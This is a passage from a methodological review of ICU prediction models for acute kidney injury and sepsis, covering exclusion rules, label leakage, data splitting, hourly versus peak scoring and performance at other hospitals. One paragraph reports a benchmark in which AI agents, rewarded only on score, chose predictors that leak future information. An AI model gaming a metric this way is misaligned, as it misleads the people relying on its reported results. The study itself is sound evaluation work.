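New or worsening AKI occurred in 5.7% of tested visits over the whole study and in 5.4% of the later tested visits used for these averages. Hinson and colleagues assumed a rate of 2.05% for untested visits. Labelling the untested visits as free of AKI therefore made the predicted risks much too low, although the AUROC fell by only 0.02. Leaving out the untested visits worked almost as well as the more complicated methods.

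That result depends on two assumptions. The 2.05% comes from how often chronic kidney disease followed earlier emergency visits, so nobody knows the true rate of AKI in the untested group. The methods also assume that patients with the same recorded facts had the same risk whether or not doctors tested them again. This may be reasonable when the predictors include most of what doctors consider before ordering a test. It would fail if doctors retested patients because of something missing from the record, such as how ill they looked.

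Rules about missing data can also change the mix of diseases. *Incremental Prognostic Value of Albumin-Anchored Inflammatory Ratios Beyond a SOFA-Based Model* excluded 626 admissions without a full set of four blood tests, as well as the 304 short stays. The patients who remained were sicker on average, and 77% had received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 61% of those left out. But only 31% of the patients who remained had been admitted for sepsis, compared with 56% of those left out.

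An exclusion rule can even remove whole hospitals. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* excluded eICU hospitals with no recorded cases, citing variable data quality. This removed two hospitals for AKI but 80 (38.5% of the total) for sepsis. A hospital that records too little data to identify sepsis might still install a sepsis model.

### Using the same rules at the bedside

Some exclusions are necessary. The creatinine criteria make little sense for a patient on long-term dialysis, because each session removes creatinine from the blood and it builds up again before the next. An alert for "new AKI" is also pointless if doctors are already treating the patient for it. *Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Critical Care Setting* (2018) gives this reason for excluding patients with AKI or chronic kidney disease on day 1, and anyone whose notes mentioned kidney trouble. A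 hospital could apply those rules at hour 24. But people with chronic kidney disease are at high risk of AKI, so excluding them denies a warning to some of the patients most likely to need it.

If the developers exclude a group, the software should recognise patients in that group and withhold its prediction. Flechet, Falini and colleagues (2019) did something similar in *Machine learning versus physicians’ prediction of acute kidney injury*, when they tested a set of online AKI models in five Belgian ICUs. They considered only adults who had neither AKI nor end-stage kidney disease on admission, so they had to check these criteria on patients who had just arrived.

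A rule that depends on future information must be changed before it can be used to select patients on arrival. *Predicting Episodes of Hypovigilance in Intensive Care Units*, a study of reduced alertness, recruited patients on arrival, so it could only require an "anticipated" stay of at least 48 hours. A hospital could ask doctors for the same estimate, but some estimates will be wrong. A model trained only on stays that actually lasted 48 hours would therefore still be used on some patients with shorter stays, who were missing from its training data.

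Researchers can also keep more patients in the study by changing the outcome they predict. Because Hinson and colleagues predicted new or worsening AKI, they could include 95,336 visits by people who arrived with stage 1 or 2. Lyu and colleagues predict repeated episodes during a stay, so a patient who has already had AKI can still get a warning about the next episode. They silence the alarm for 12 hours after each episode.

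When some patients remain excluded, *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026) recommends a diagram showing how many patients each rule removed, a comparison of excluded and included patients, and results for several exclusion thresholds. An AKI team could, for example, evaluate its model with minimum stays of 24, 36 and 48 hours.

When the outcome is unknown for some patients, reporting a range is more honest than leaving them out. Suppose a model raises 120 alerts, of which 60 are correct, 40 are false and 20 concern patients who had no further creatinine tests. Leaving out those 20 gives a positive predictive value of 60 / 100 = 60%. The true value lies between 60 / 120 = 50%, if all 20 alerts were false, and 80 / 120 = 67%, if all 20 were correct.

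## Information the model should not have had

Leakage means training or testing a model with information that would not be available at the prediction time. Counting back from the onset is one form, and excluding patients because of what happened to them later is another. Leakage can also enter through the predictors or the way researchers divide the data. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* compares leakage to accidentally revealing who received the drug in a clinical trial. If most cases in a dataset come from one source and most controls from another, and someone numbers the patients one source at a time, an algorithm can predict the outcome from the patient number.

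*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the usual "no time machine" rule, which forbids any input from after the prediction time, is too simple. It recommends that developers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions, and it describes both appropriate and inappropriate leakage. Whether an input is acceptable or misleading can depend on how the model will be used. An antibiotic order, for example, is a reasonable predictor for a model that ranks patients already under treatment for sepsis, but a poor one for a model meant to prompt the first dose.

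Four routes matter most for an AKI model:

| Route | Example | Could staff have the information at the prediction time? |
|---|---|---|
| Records written later | A discharge code for kidney failure, used at hour 24 | No |
| Parts of the label among the predictors | Three hours of low urine output, when six define AKI | Yes, unless the calculation uses later results |
| Clinicians' reactions | An order for a kidney ultrasound | Yes, once a doctor has placed it |
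| One patient in both the training and the test data | The hour-42 row in training and the hour-54 row in the test | Yes, but the test no longer measures performance on new patients |

### Records written later

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three algorithms to predict death from the diagnosis codes of the same hospital admission. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 2.0% ended in death. The models had no vital signs, blood tests or drugs, but logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than published models that used many more kinds of data from the same database.

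The codes with the most weight explain the score. They included cardiac arrest, brain death and a palliative care encounter, which coders add after the patient is discharged or dies. A less obvious clue, a superficial injury to the cornea, was the 17th most important code for one algorithm. Ramadan and colleagues suggest this is because staff record such minor problems when a patient is stable.

A review of 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data, taking the most cited per year first, found that 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission. Of those 92, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as predictors, although the documentation of both MIMIC versions warns against it. The review doesn't show how much the codes inflated each study's score. A model that uses only codes for diabetes and high blood pressure, which doctors usually know about on arrival, may gain little from hindsight, but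 one that uses every code could gain a great deal.

Some hospital systems mark whether each coded condition was present on admission. Coders assign this mark after they have assigned the code, so it does not show whether the diagnosis was known at admission. For example, doctors may find appendicitis in a patient who arrived the day before with unexplained abdominal pain. The appendicitis is correctly marked as present on admission, but a model at the bedside could not have used the diagnosis on the first day. Ramadan and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these marks. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided the hospital has not revised them since.

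Total length of stay is another common leak. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death. An audit found that an earlier version had included total length of ICU stay as a predictor. The researchers removed it and replaced all their previous results.

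Automated model building could make such mistakes more common. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to choose the predictors for models of death in hospital. Some of the available predictors leaked information that staff would not have in time, such as length of stay and later procedures. When the instructions rewarded only the score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek each picked a leaking predictor in 10 of 10 runs. Neither did so in 10 runs when explicitly told to predict at admission. Two models tested a month earlier still picked leaking predictors despite that instruction, in 9 and 4 of 10 runs. A simple program that adds whichever predictor most improves the score also chose leaking ones, so the problem is not specific to language models.

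Bao and colleagues also show that leakage can be hard to detect from the AUROC. Leaking predictors changed the AUROC only slightly but had a large effect on the AUPRC. In their synthetic data, one model's AUPRC was 0.45 with the leaking predictors and 0.27 without them.

Blood test results can also leak future information if researchers date them by when staff took the sample. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes when the laboratory produces a result from when clinicians can see it. Suppose a nurse takes the invented patient's blood at hour 48, the laboratory enters the result at hour 50, and the hospital's data system passes it to the model at hour 51. A researcher who dates results by sampling time would give the model his creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL for a prediction at hour 49, two hours too early.

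Later corrections can also give a model information it would not have had at the time. If a nurse enters a patient's weight as 170 kg and a colleague changes it to 70 the next day, many databases keep only the 70. A model running on the first day would have used 170 and set the patient's urine output threshold at 85 ml an hour instead of 35. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against using final database values in place of those visible at the time.

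If a database doesn't show when each entry was stored, researchers can assume a delay. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes models that estimate blood test results in intensive care without using blood gas and metabolic results from the hour of the prediction or the hour before.

Timing errors don't always matter much. In the data behind *TWICE* (2026), a model of the course of ICU stays, 10.15% of clinical notes were timestamped earlier than they were created. After the researchers moved every note to the time when staff first filed it, a comparison model's average AUROC across 44 prediction tasks fell only from 0.8444 to 0.8434. The data included each note's type but not its text, which would probably have revealed more.

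### Parts of the label among the predictors

The invented man meets the urine criterion for AKI at hour 36, after six hours of low output. Suppose a model makes a prediction at hour 33 from the previous 12 hours of data, with a two-hour gap before the prediction window. Three of the six hours that define his AKI are in the observation window, two are in the gap and only one is in the prediction window. An alert at hour 33 would count as a correct prediction, even though the model already had data from half of the low-output period.

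A model could succeed here just by counting consecutive hours of low urine output, with no other information about the kidneys. If each such hour has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a patient who has had three in a row has a 51% chance (0.8³) of reaching six. After five, the chance is 80%.

Hourani and colleagues use this arrangement of windows, and urine output is among their model's two strongest predictors. They describe the two-hour gap as a way to prevent leakage, but the urine criterion looks back six hours. With a prediction at time *t* and an onset at time *T*, the number of shared hours is

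6 − (*T* − *t*),

as long as this is positive. Onsets between two and six hours after the prediction therefore still overlap with the observation window. A six-hour gap would remove the overlap for stage 1 AKI, at the cost of ignoring the most imminent cases. Removing it for creatinine would take a gap of 48 hours for the absolute criterion and seven days for the relative one, which is longer than most ICU stays.

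With creatinine, the overlap often comes from the baseline. Suppose researchers use the lowest creatinine on day 1 as the baseline and give the model both that value and the latest one as predictors. If the lowest value is 1.1 and the latest is 1.3, the model can learn that a further rise of 0.1 will meet the absolute criterion, provided the samples are close enough together.

Chance variation in the baseline can also create a false link between low creatinine and AKI. A patient's creatinine might be steady at about 1.0, apart from one day-1 result of 0.8 after a large infusion of fluid. A result of 1.1 the next day then meets the absolute criterion, although kidney function has not changed. An algorithm trained on many such patients can learn that an unusually low day-1 creatinine predicts AKI, when the low result only makes the later rise look larger.

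Whether these overlaps count as leakage depends on where the information comes from and what the developers claim. Giving the model a baseline calculated from the whole stay, or a ratio based on it, is clearly leakage. For example, if a patient's creatinine were 1.5 on day 1 and reached its lowest value, 0.9, on day 6, the day 1 ratio would be 1.67, which would reveal the later recovery. Hourani and colleagues avoid this in their labels by comparing each result only with earlier ones.

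Low urine output in the past three hours differs from information the model should not have had, because a nurse could read it from the chart. Using it is legitimate early detection if the alert draws attention to a decline that staff have missed. But the developers should not describe the alert as predicting an injury before there was any sign of it. A score that combines early detection with prediction before any sign doesn't show how well the model does at either.

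Other fields offer more extreme cases. *Label leakage unmasked* examines autism screening models that use the answers to a questionnaire to predict a label defined by the total score on that questionnaire, so the models reconstruct the scoring rule. According to the review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, many models of chronic kidney disease use the kidney tests that define the disease. The review accepts such models for automated classification but not as evidence of early prediction. AKI models usually fall between these examples and a true forecast, because part of the AKI definition is still unmet when the model runs.

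Researchers can measure how much a model adds by comparing it with a simple rule that tracks progress towards the criteria. For each row, they would calculate three fractions:

- consecutive hours of low urine output, divided by 6;
- the latest creatinine minus the lowest of the preceding 48 hours, divided by 0.3;
- the latest creatinine divided by the baseline, minus 1, with the result divided by 0.5.

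A patient's progress towards AKI is the largest of the fractions, and it reaches 1 when the patient meets any of the criteria. At hour 33 the man's fractions are 3/6 = 0.50, 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18, with his first value in the unit as the baseline, so his progress is 0.50. Three hours earlier it was 0.33.

The researchers can then rank the test rows by this number alone. If this ranking reached an AUROC of 0.80 and the full model reached 0.84, a short calculation that a nurse could check would provide most of the model's ability to rank patients. They should also evaluate the model on rows where urine output is normal and creatinine has not risen. The AUROC will probably be lower there, but it better describes how well the model predicts AKI before patients begin to meet the criteria.

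Dropping urine output and creatinine from the predictors is a less useful test, because it removes not only the overlap but also two of the best sources of information about the kidneys.

### Clinicians' reactions

Suppose a doctor notices the man's low urine output and orders a kidney ultrasound at hour 45, and a model that uses such orders as predictors raises an alert at hour 54. If the researchers define AKI by creatinine alone, his onset comes at hour 60, so they credit the model with six hours' warning even though the doctor acted nine hours before the alert.

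This example does not break the "no time machine" rule, because the order was in the record at hour 54. Yang and colleagues treat dependence on clinical judgement as a separate problem from leakage in time, and checking the time stamps will not reveal it. They cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays, where models using only administrative data and the activity of the care team performed almost as well as published models built on full records.

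The best-known test of this problem concerns sepsis. The records company Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They gave each stay the highest score that the model had produced before a cut-off, and then moved the cut-off earlier:

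| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes predictions made after sepsis had begun, so it is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts. The last row is the closest to what doctors would want from an early warning, and there the model did no better than guessing, with a positive predictive value about the same as the frequency of sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

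The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because an earlier cut-off leaves less data and a longer wait until the outcome. To separate these effects from that of the model's use of orders, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, basic patient details and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would have occurred without any orders among the predictors, and the remaining 0.06 may reflect its reliance on them.

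The scoring method may have made all the models look worse. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of those without it stayed for more than 86 hours. The model produced three scores an hour, so a typical patient without sepsis had many more chances to reach a high score. This could explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that organisations with other workflows had reported benefits from the model.

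These results are now mainly of historical interest, although more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, based on gradient-boosted trees that each hospital can adapt to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For correctly flagged patients, the median warning before the first sign of clinical suspicion ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

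In a second evaluation, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits without showing staff its scores. For the main definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic. But they had dated the onset of sepsis by the earliest culture or antibiotic, so these cut-offs removed few predictions that the main analysis had counted. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model works before doctors suspect sepsis.

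When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions before the first lactate test, the AUROC dropped to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. The AUROC may therefore have dropped partly because the mix of patients was different, not only because the information in the lactate order was lost.

Clinicians can also suspect sepsis well before the time of the label. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the usual research definition of sepsis. An alert five hours before that point would count as early under the research definition, even though it came two hours after clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

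The sepsis experiments have no AKI equivalent here, but the conditions are similar. Creatinine rises late, so doctors have time to react before the onset time defined by a creatinine-based label. Researchers could repeat the AKI evaluation using only predictions made before the first kidney ultrasound, call to a kidney specialist or unscheduled creatinine test. They would need to try several such signs of suspicion, because a routine order may not reflect any suspicion and doctors do not record every suspicion they have.

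Removing orders from the predictors only partly helps. A worried doctor may also ask for more frequent blood pressure readings, which look like ordinary vital signs. A hospital can still rank patients whom staff already suspect of having AKI with a model that depends on such signals, but it should not expect the model to find patients whom staff have missed.

### One patient on both sides of the test

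If researchers split the data into training and test sets by row, the same patient can end up in both. The invented man's rows at hours 42 and 54 contain the same age and weight, their 24-hour observation windows share 12 hours, and the creatinine rule gives them the same label. An algorithm that has memorised the row at hour 42 can label the row at hour 54 correctly without having learned anything that applies to other patients.

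This happens to nearly everyone in a random split. If each row has an 80% chance of going into the training data, then for a test row from a patient with four rows, the chance that at least one of the other three is in training is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

Splitting the data by ICU stay only partly solves the problem, because one patient's stays can still fall in different parts of the data. Nearly a third of the stays in MIMIC-IV are repeat stays, and a returning patient has the same chronic diseases and often a similar baseline creatinine. Hourani and colleagues therefore kept all the windows from all of a patient's stays in the same part.

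Information can also pass between the training and test data while researchers prepare them. Researchers may replace missing creatinine values with the average of all patients, choose the predictors that best separate all cases from controls, or copy rare cases to balance the classes. If they do this before splitting the data, the test patients influence the model. Including the test patients will usually change an average over thousands of patients very little. Copying cases is more serious because the same row can then appear in both the training and test data.

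*A Leakage-Aware Multimodal Evaluation Framework for Early Intraoperative Acute Kidney Injury Prediction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these risks in predicting acute kidney injury (AKI) after surgery. The study covered 2,413 operations, of which 180 were followed by AKI. The model was given only facts known before surgery and monitor readings from the first 60 minutes of the operation. The researchers labelled AKI by comparing the highest creatinine in the week after surgery with the most recent value from the 30 days before surgery.

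They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, or folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the other four. In each round, they calculated the scaling of the monitor readings from the training folds only.

Nguyen and colleagues' best model combined the predictions of three others, a method called stacking. Stacking can also cause leakage, because a model's predictions for patients in its own training data are usually too accurate. A combining model trained on those predictions would give too much weight to whichever of the three had memorised the most. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs only on predictions for patients whom the three models had not trained on.

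The stacked model reached an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.729 for a random forest and 0.648 for a network that used only monitor readings. The researchers argue that without strict controls, the performance of models like this network can be overstated. They did not run a version without the controls, so the experiment does not show by how much. The article also doesn't say whether they kept repeat operations on the same person in one fold. Scoring the same models again with each control removed in turn would show which controls matter for predicting acute kidney injury (AKI).

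## One model, several scores

A finished model that runs every hour produces dozens of risk scores for each patient, and researchers have to decide which of them count in the test. They use three main methods:

- *Fixed-time scoring* uses one score per patient, from a set number of hours before onset. It shows how well the model separates future cases from other patients at that distance. Like counting back from the outcome, it is impossible at the bedside.
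- *Peak scoring* uses each patient's highest score before onset, or the highest of the whole stay if there is no onset. It shows whether the model would ever have raised an alarm for that patient.
- *Hourly scoring* uses every score up to the onset or the end of the stay, each with its own yes-or-no label. It shows whether a high score now means that the outcome is likely soon.

Researchers either follow controls to the end of their stay or use onset matching, which assigns each control the onset time of a case and ends the control's record there.

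### Two patients, six results

Here are invented hourly risks for two patients. The first develops AKI at hour 6, and the second leaves the unit at hour 10 without it.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 60% | Onset | | | |
| Control | 35% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 65% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

With a two-hour prediction window, the case's scores at hours 4 and 5 count as "yes". Onset matching gives the control a made-up onset at hour 6, so only the control's first five scores count.

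| Method | Control followed to discharge | With onset matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, two hours before the end point | 30% against 5%: right order | 30% against 40%: wrong order |
| Peak | 60% against 65%: wrong order | 60% against 50%: right order |
| Hourly | 17 of 24 pairs in the right order (0.71) | 11 of 16 pairs in the right order (0.69) |

Without matching, fixed-time scoring looks good because the control is calm just before leaving, while peak scoring looks bad because the control has one brief rise at hour 6, after the case's record has ended. Hourly scoring compares each "yes" hour with every "no" hour, including the case's own early hours, so a few unusual scores matter less.

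### Boston models in Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares the three methods most directly, though for sepsis rather than AKI. Researchers in Berlin used neural networks trained on MIMIC-IV to predict every hour whether sepsis would begin in the next six hours. They applied the networks without retraining to 40,132 stays from 2012 to 2021 in eight ICUs at the Charité, a large university hospital. Sepsis occurred in 10.3% of the Berlin stays and 5.6% of the 67,056 stays in MIMIC-IV, although the definitions of sepsis differed slightly.

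With hourly scoring and no onset matching, the AUROC was 0.84 in MIMIC-IV and 0.67 in Berlin. In Berlin, fixed-time scoring, six hours before onset, gave only 0.61, while peak scoring gave about the same result as hourly scoring. In MIMIC-IV, fixed-time scoring was slightly above hourly scoring and peak scoring was below it, so no method always gives the highest AUROC.

Onset matching changed the AUROC as follows:

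| Method | MIMIC-IV | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | −0.14 | Little change |
| Hourly | −0.06 | Little change |
| Peak | +0.04 | +0.08 |

Matching lowers the AUROCs in MIMIC-IV because it removes the calm hours before controls are discharged. Without matching, fixed-time scoring takes each control's only score from six hours before the end point, when most controls are nearly well enough to leave. Matching moves that score to an earlier, less settled part of the stay. The researchers plotted predicted risk over time and found that it fell markedly towards discharge in unmatched controls, but stayed closer to the risk of patients with sepsis in matched controls. Hourly scoring loses the same calm hours, but it also counts other hours, so its AUROC drops less.

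Peak scoring moves the other way because a longer record gives a control more chances of a high score. In MIMIC-IV, the median stay was 0.8 days (19 hours) for patients with sepsis and 1.7 days (41 hours) for controls. Suppose a control has an independent 2% chance of a false high score each hour. The chance of at least one is then 32% over 19 hours (1 − 0.98^19) and 56% over 41 hours (1 − 0.98^41). Real scores from neighbouring hours are similar, which weakens the effect. Matching shortens the controls' records and removes many of these false peaks.

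The researchers give the same explanation for the rise in Berlin, but the median stay there was 2.0 days for patients with sepsis and 1.0 for controls. The explanation can still hold if sepsis usually began early in the stay, because hours after onset do not count. The 0.8-day figure for MIMIC-IV is short for patients with sepsis and may cover only the time up to onset.

The scoring method also affected two conclusions a hospital might draw. Without matching, the hourly AUROC was 0.17 lower in Berlin than in MIMIC-IV, but with matching it was 0.11 lower. About a third of the apparent drop in performance therefore depends on whether the researchers matched the controls. The neural networks beat logistic regression in every main comparison except fixed-time scoring in Berlin without matching, where logistic regression did better.

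### What the alarms would look like

An AUROC of 0.67 gives little idea of how often the model would sound an alarm in a working day, so the researchers also set a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity and counted the alarms. They then repeated the count with alarms silenced for four hours after each one.

| Alarms per patient per hour | MIMIC-IV, sepsis | MIMIC-IV, no sepsis | Berlin, sepsis | Berlin, no sepsis |
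|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| With a four-hour silence | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Even with silencing, a Berlin unit with 12 patients, none of them septic, would get about 40 alarms a day (12 × 24 × 0.14). Staff would also learn little from an alarm, because patients with sepsis set off only 1.3 times as many alarms as other patients, compared with three times as many in MIMIC-IV. The researchers consider the rates plausible for an early warning system but say that only a prospective test could show whether staff would accept them. The 80% sensitivity applies to the model before silencing, which removes correct alarms as well as false ones.

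### When the controls go home within hours

Peak scoring can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. They first used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, fell from 14.5% to about 4%.

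In this group, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it. Many patients without sepsis therefore had less time to produce a false peak than the eight hours allowed for those with sepsis. Peak scoring also excluded any false alerts that patients with sepsis set off before those eight hours.

But the drop to 0.62 may exaggerate the problem. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them, so the model's higher scores in the early hours, when sepsis was most common, did not raise the average. Dutta and colleagues tested a version trained on their own hospitals' data, also with an eight-hour window, and found a much smaller difference, with AUROCs of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. Their per-prediction AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department but only 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly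 everyone is ill and cases are harder to pick out.

### The case for hourly scoring

The Berlin researchers prefer hourly scoring without onset matching. Staff monitor patients until they leave, so a realistic test should include the calm final hours. The positive predictive value then shows how likely sepsis is within the next few hours, which is what a doctor wants to know when an alarm sounds. With peak scoring, it is only the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis at some point.

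Hourly scoring also lets researchers change the prediction window without retraining the model, which helps them check whether it is detecting early sepsis. The Berlin team tried windows of up to 100 hours. A model that still ranks patients well with such long windows is probably responding to general poor health or local habits instead. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 with the longest windows in Berlin but stayed higher in MIMIC-IV.

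These reasons justify reporting hourly scores, but not reporting them alone. The calm hours are realistic but easy to classify, and staff rarely need software to recognize that a patient who is ready for discharge is at low risk. Researchers can show how much these hours affect the AUROC by reporting it with and without onset matching.

Another objection to hourly scoring is that it counts hours rather than patients, which gives long stays more influence. The Berlin team weighted the hours to offset this. But a false alarm in a long stay then counts for less than one in a short stay, although a nurse has to respond to both. Weighted precision is therefore not the share of alarms that are correct.

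Weighting also does not show whether a warning came in time. Suppose that 100 patients develop AKI and each has six "yes" hours before onset. One model flags all six hours in 50 of the patients and none in the others. Another flags only the last three hours, but in all 100. Both have an hourly sensitivity of 50%, but the first gives six hours' warning for half of the patients and the second gives three hours' warning for all of them. Which is better depends on what doctors can do in three hours.

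Many sepsis models have not been tested on the full stay. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction models*, reviewed 91 studies and found that only 54.9% had used this full-window validation.

### Counting events and alarms

Event-level measures address timing more directly. The event recall and alarm precision that Lyu and colleagues used for AKI build on earlier work, including *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019). The system in that study predicted dangerously poor circulation in a Swiss ICU, with a new score every five minutes. After each alarm, it stayed silent for 30 minutes. An event counted as predicted if there was an alarm in the preceding eight hours, excluding the last five minutes. By this measure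 the system predicted 90.0% of events, and 81.8% more than two hours ahead. Its AUPRC was 0.47 when the researchers scored every time point and 0.63 when they scored alarms and events.

The two kinds of score can even disagree about how much a new method helps. Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, compared ways of training a neural network to predict circulatory failure within 12 hours:

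| Training method and alarm rule | AUPRC by time point | AUPRC by alarm and event |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.390 | 0.660 |
| Yes-or-no labels, softened for distant events | 0.405 | 0.764 |
| Time-to-event model | 0.407 | 0.752 |
| Time-to-event model with softened event times | 0.407 | 0.775 |
| The same model, with priority for imminent events | 0.407 | 0.795 |

The methods differ by less than 0.02 when scored by time point but by more than 0.13 when scored by event. The last two rows use the same trained network, and only the rule that turns its predicted risks into alarms is different. That rule gives more weight to a risk in the next hour than to an equal risk ten hours away.

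Yèche and colleagues also show that reducing false alarms meant catching fewer events and giving less warning. For deterioration within 24 hours in MIMIC-III, the network with yes-or-no labels caught 66.7% of events when 60% of its alarms were correct, and its first alarm came 6.2 hours ahead on average. Raising the threshold until 80% of alarms were correct reduced the share of events caught to 52.4% and the average warning to 3.4 hours.

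Event recall counts each detected event once, but alarm precision counts every correct alarm, so ten correct alarms about one patient can make a system look precise. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (Handler, Feied and Gillam, 2021) objects to giving all correct alerts the same value and proposes weighting each one by its benefit or harm at the time it arrives. The first alert about an event may prompt treatment, while the fifth may only interrupt someone. Weighting fits this problem well, but two hospitals could reasonably choose different weights.

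Simpler solutions limit how often an event or a patient can count:

- *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) matches alerts to events one to one and reports the number of raw alerts per detected event. For deterioration, however, an alert up to two hours after the event can still count as a match, so the score mixes prediction with detection.
- *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* takes the highest score in each separate 12-hour block, which gives long and short stays similar chances of a false peak within a block. It also fixes the number of alerts per hour and reports how many cases of sepsis the model would catch early each day, which is easy for a hospital to compare with its staffing.

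The effect of muting alerts is hard to judge without event-level scores. When Tuttle and colleagues muted Epic's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts caused later ones, closer to sepsis, to be muted. That would be dangerous, but the muted alerts may also have followed a timely warning, such as one seven hours before onset. Counting the patients who received at least one alert in the eight hours before onset would distinguish the two cases.

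### Risks that jump from one reading to the next

Two models can rank patients equally well even if one gives steady risk estimates and the other's fluctuate. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, measured steadiness in two ways. Their stability score takes every pair of predictions for a patient that are at most ten minutes apart, divides the change in risk by the time between them, and averages the results. A lower score means steadier predictions. If the risk rises from 0.30 to 0.35 in ten minutes, that pair contributes 0.005 per minute. They also counted *flips*, the number of times the risk crossed the alert threshold of 0.5 in either direction. A risk that alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 has a good stability score but flips at every reading.

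They tested six models on six tasks, none of which involved predicting AKI. For transfer from the emergency department to intensive care, gradient-boosted trees and GPT-2, a small language model retrained on hospital records, had almost identical AUROCs of 0.887 and 0.888. But GPT-2 averaged 1.62 flips per patient, more than twice the trees' 0.76. Models with fewer flips were sometimes less accurate. For dangerously high potassium, a version of GPT-2 that first forecast the next entries in the record reduced the flips from 1.71 to 0.31, but its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.78. Qwen3-32B, a general language model with no training on the task, averaged 2.83 flips.

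A model that gave every patient the same risk all day would be perfectly stable but useless, and a patient's risk score should rise sharply if they suddenly bleed. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a real change in the patient from noise, and that it tends to be worse in databases with more frequent measurements. The flip count also depends on the threshold. Hourani and colleagues set theirs for AKI at 12.5%, so counting flips at 50% would be a poor guide to how often their alert would switch on and off.

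## Other hospitals and later years

A finished model often scores differently at a new hospital, or at its own hospital a few years later. The patients may differ, for instance by being older or having more heart failure. Staff may measure and treat them differently, so the same entry in the record no longer indicates the same risk. The label may also have changed meaning, and then the score can fall even though the model works as well as before.

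A model's positive predictive value can fall at another hospital because the condition is rarer among the patients tested there. Lee and colleagues developed their AKI models at a Korean hospital and tested them on MIMIC-IV, which contains data from a Boston hospital. The transformer trained on data up to onset ranked patients better in Boston than in Korea, with an AUROC of 0.962 against 0.924, but its positive predictive value fell from 40% to 21%. Because of the study's entry rules, AKI was less than half as common among the Boston patients (4.9% against 11.4%). If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, this difference alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to 21%.

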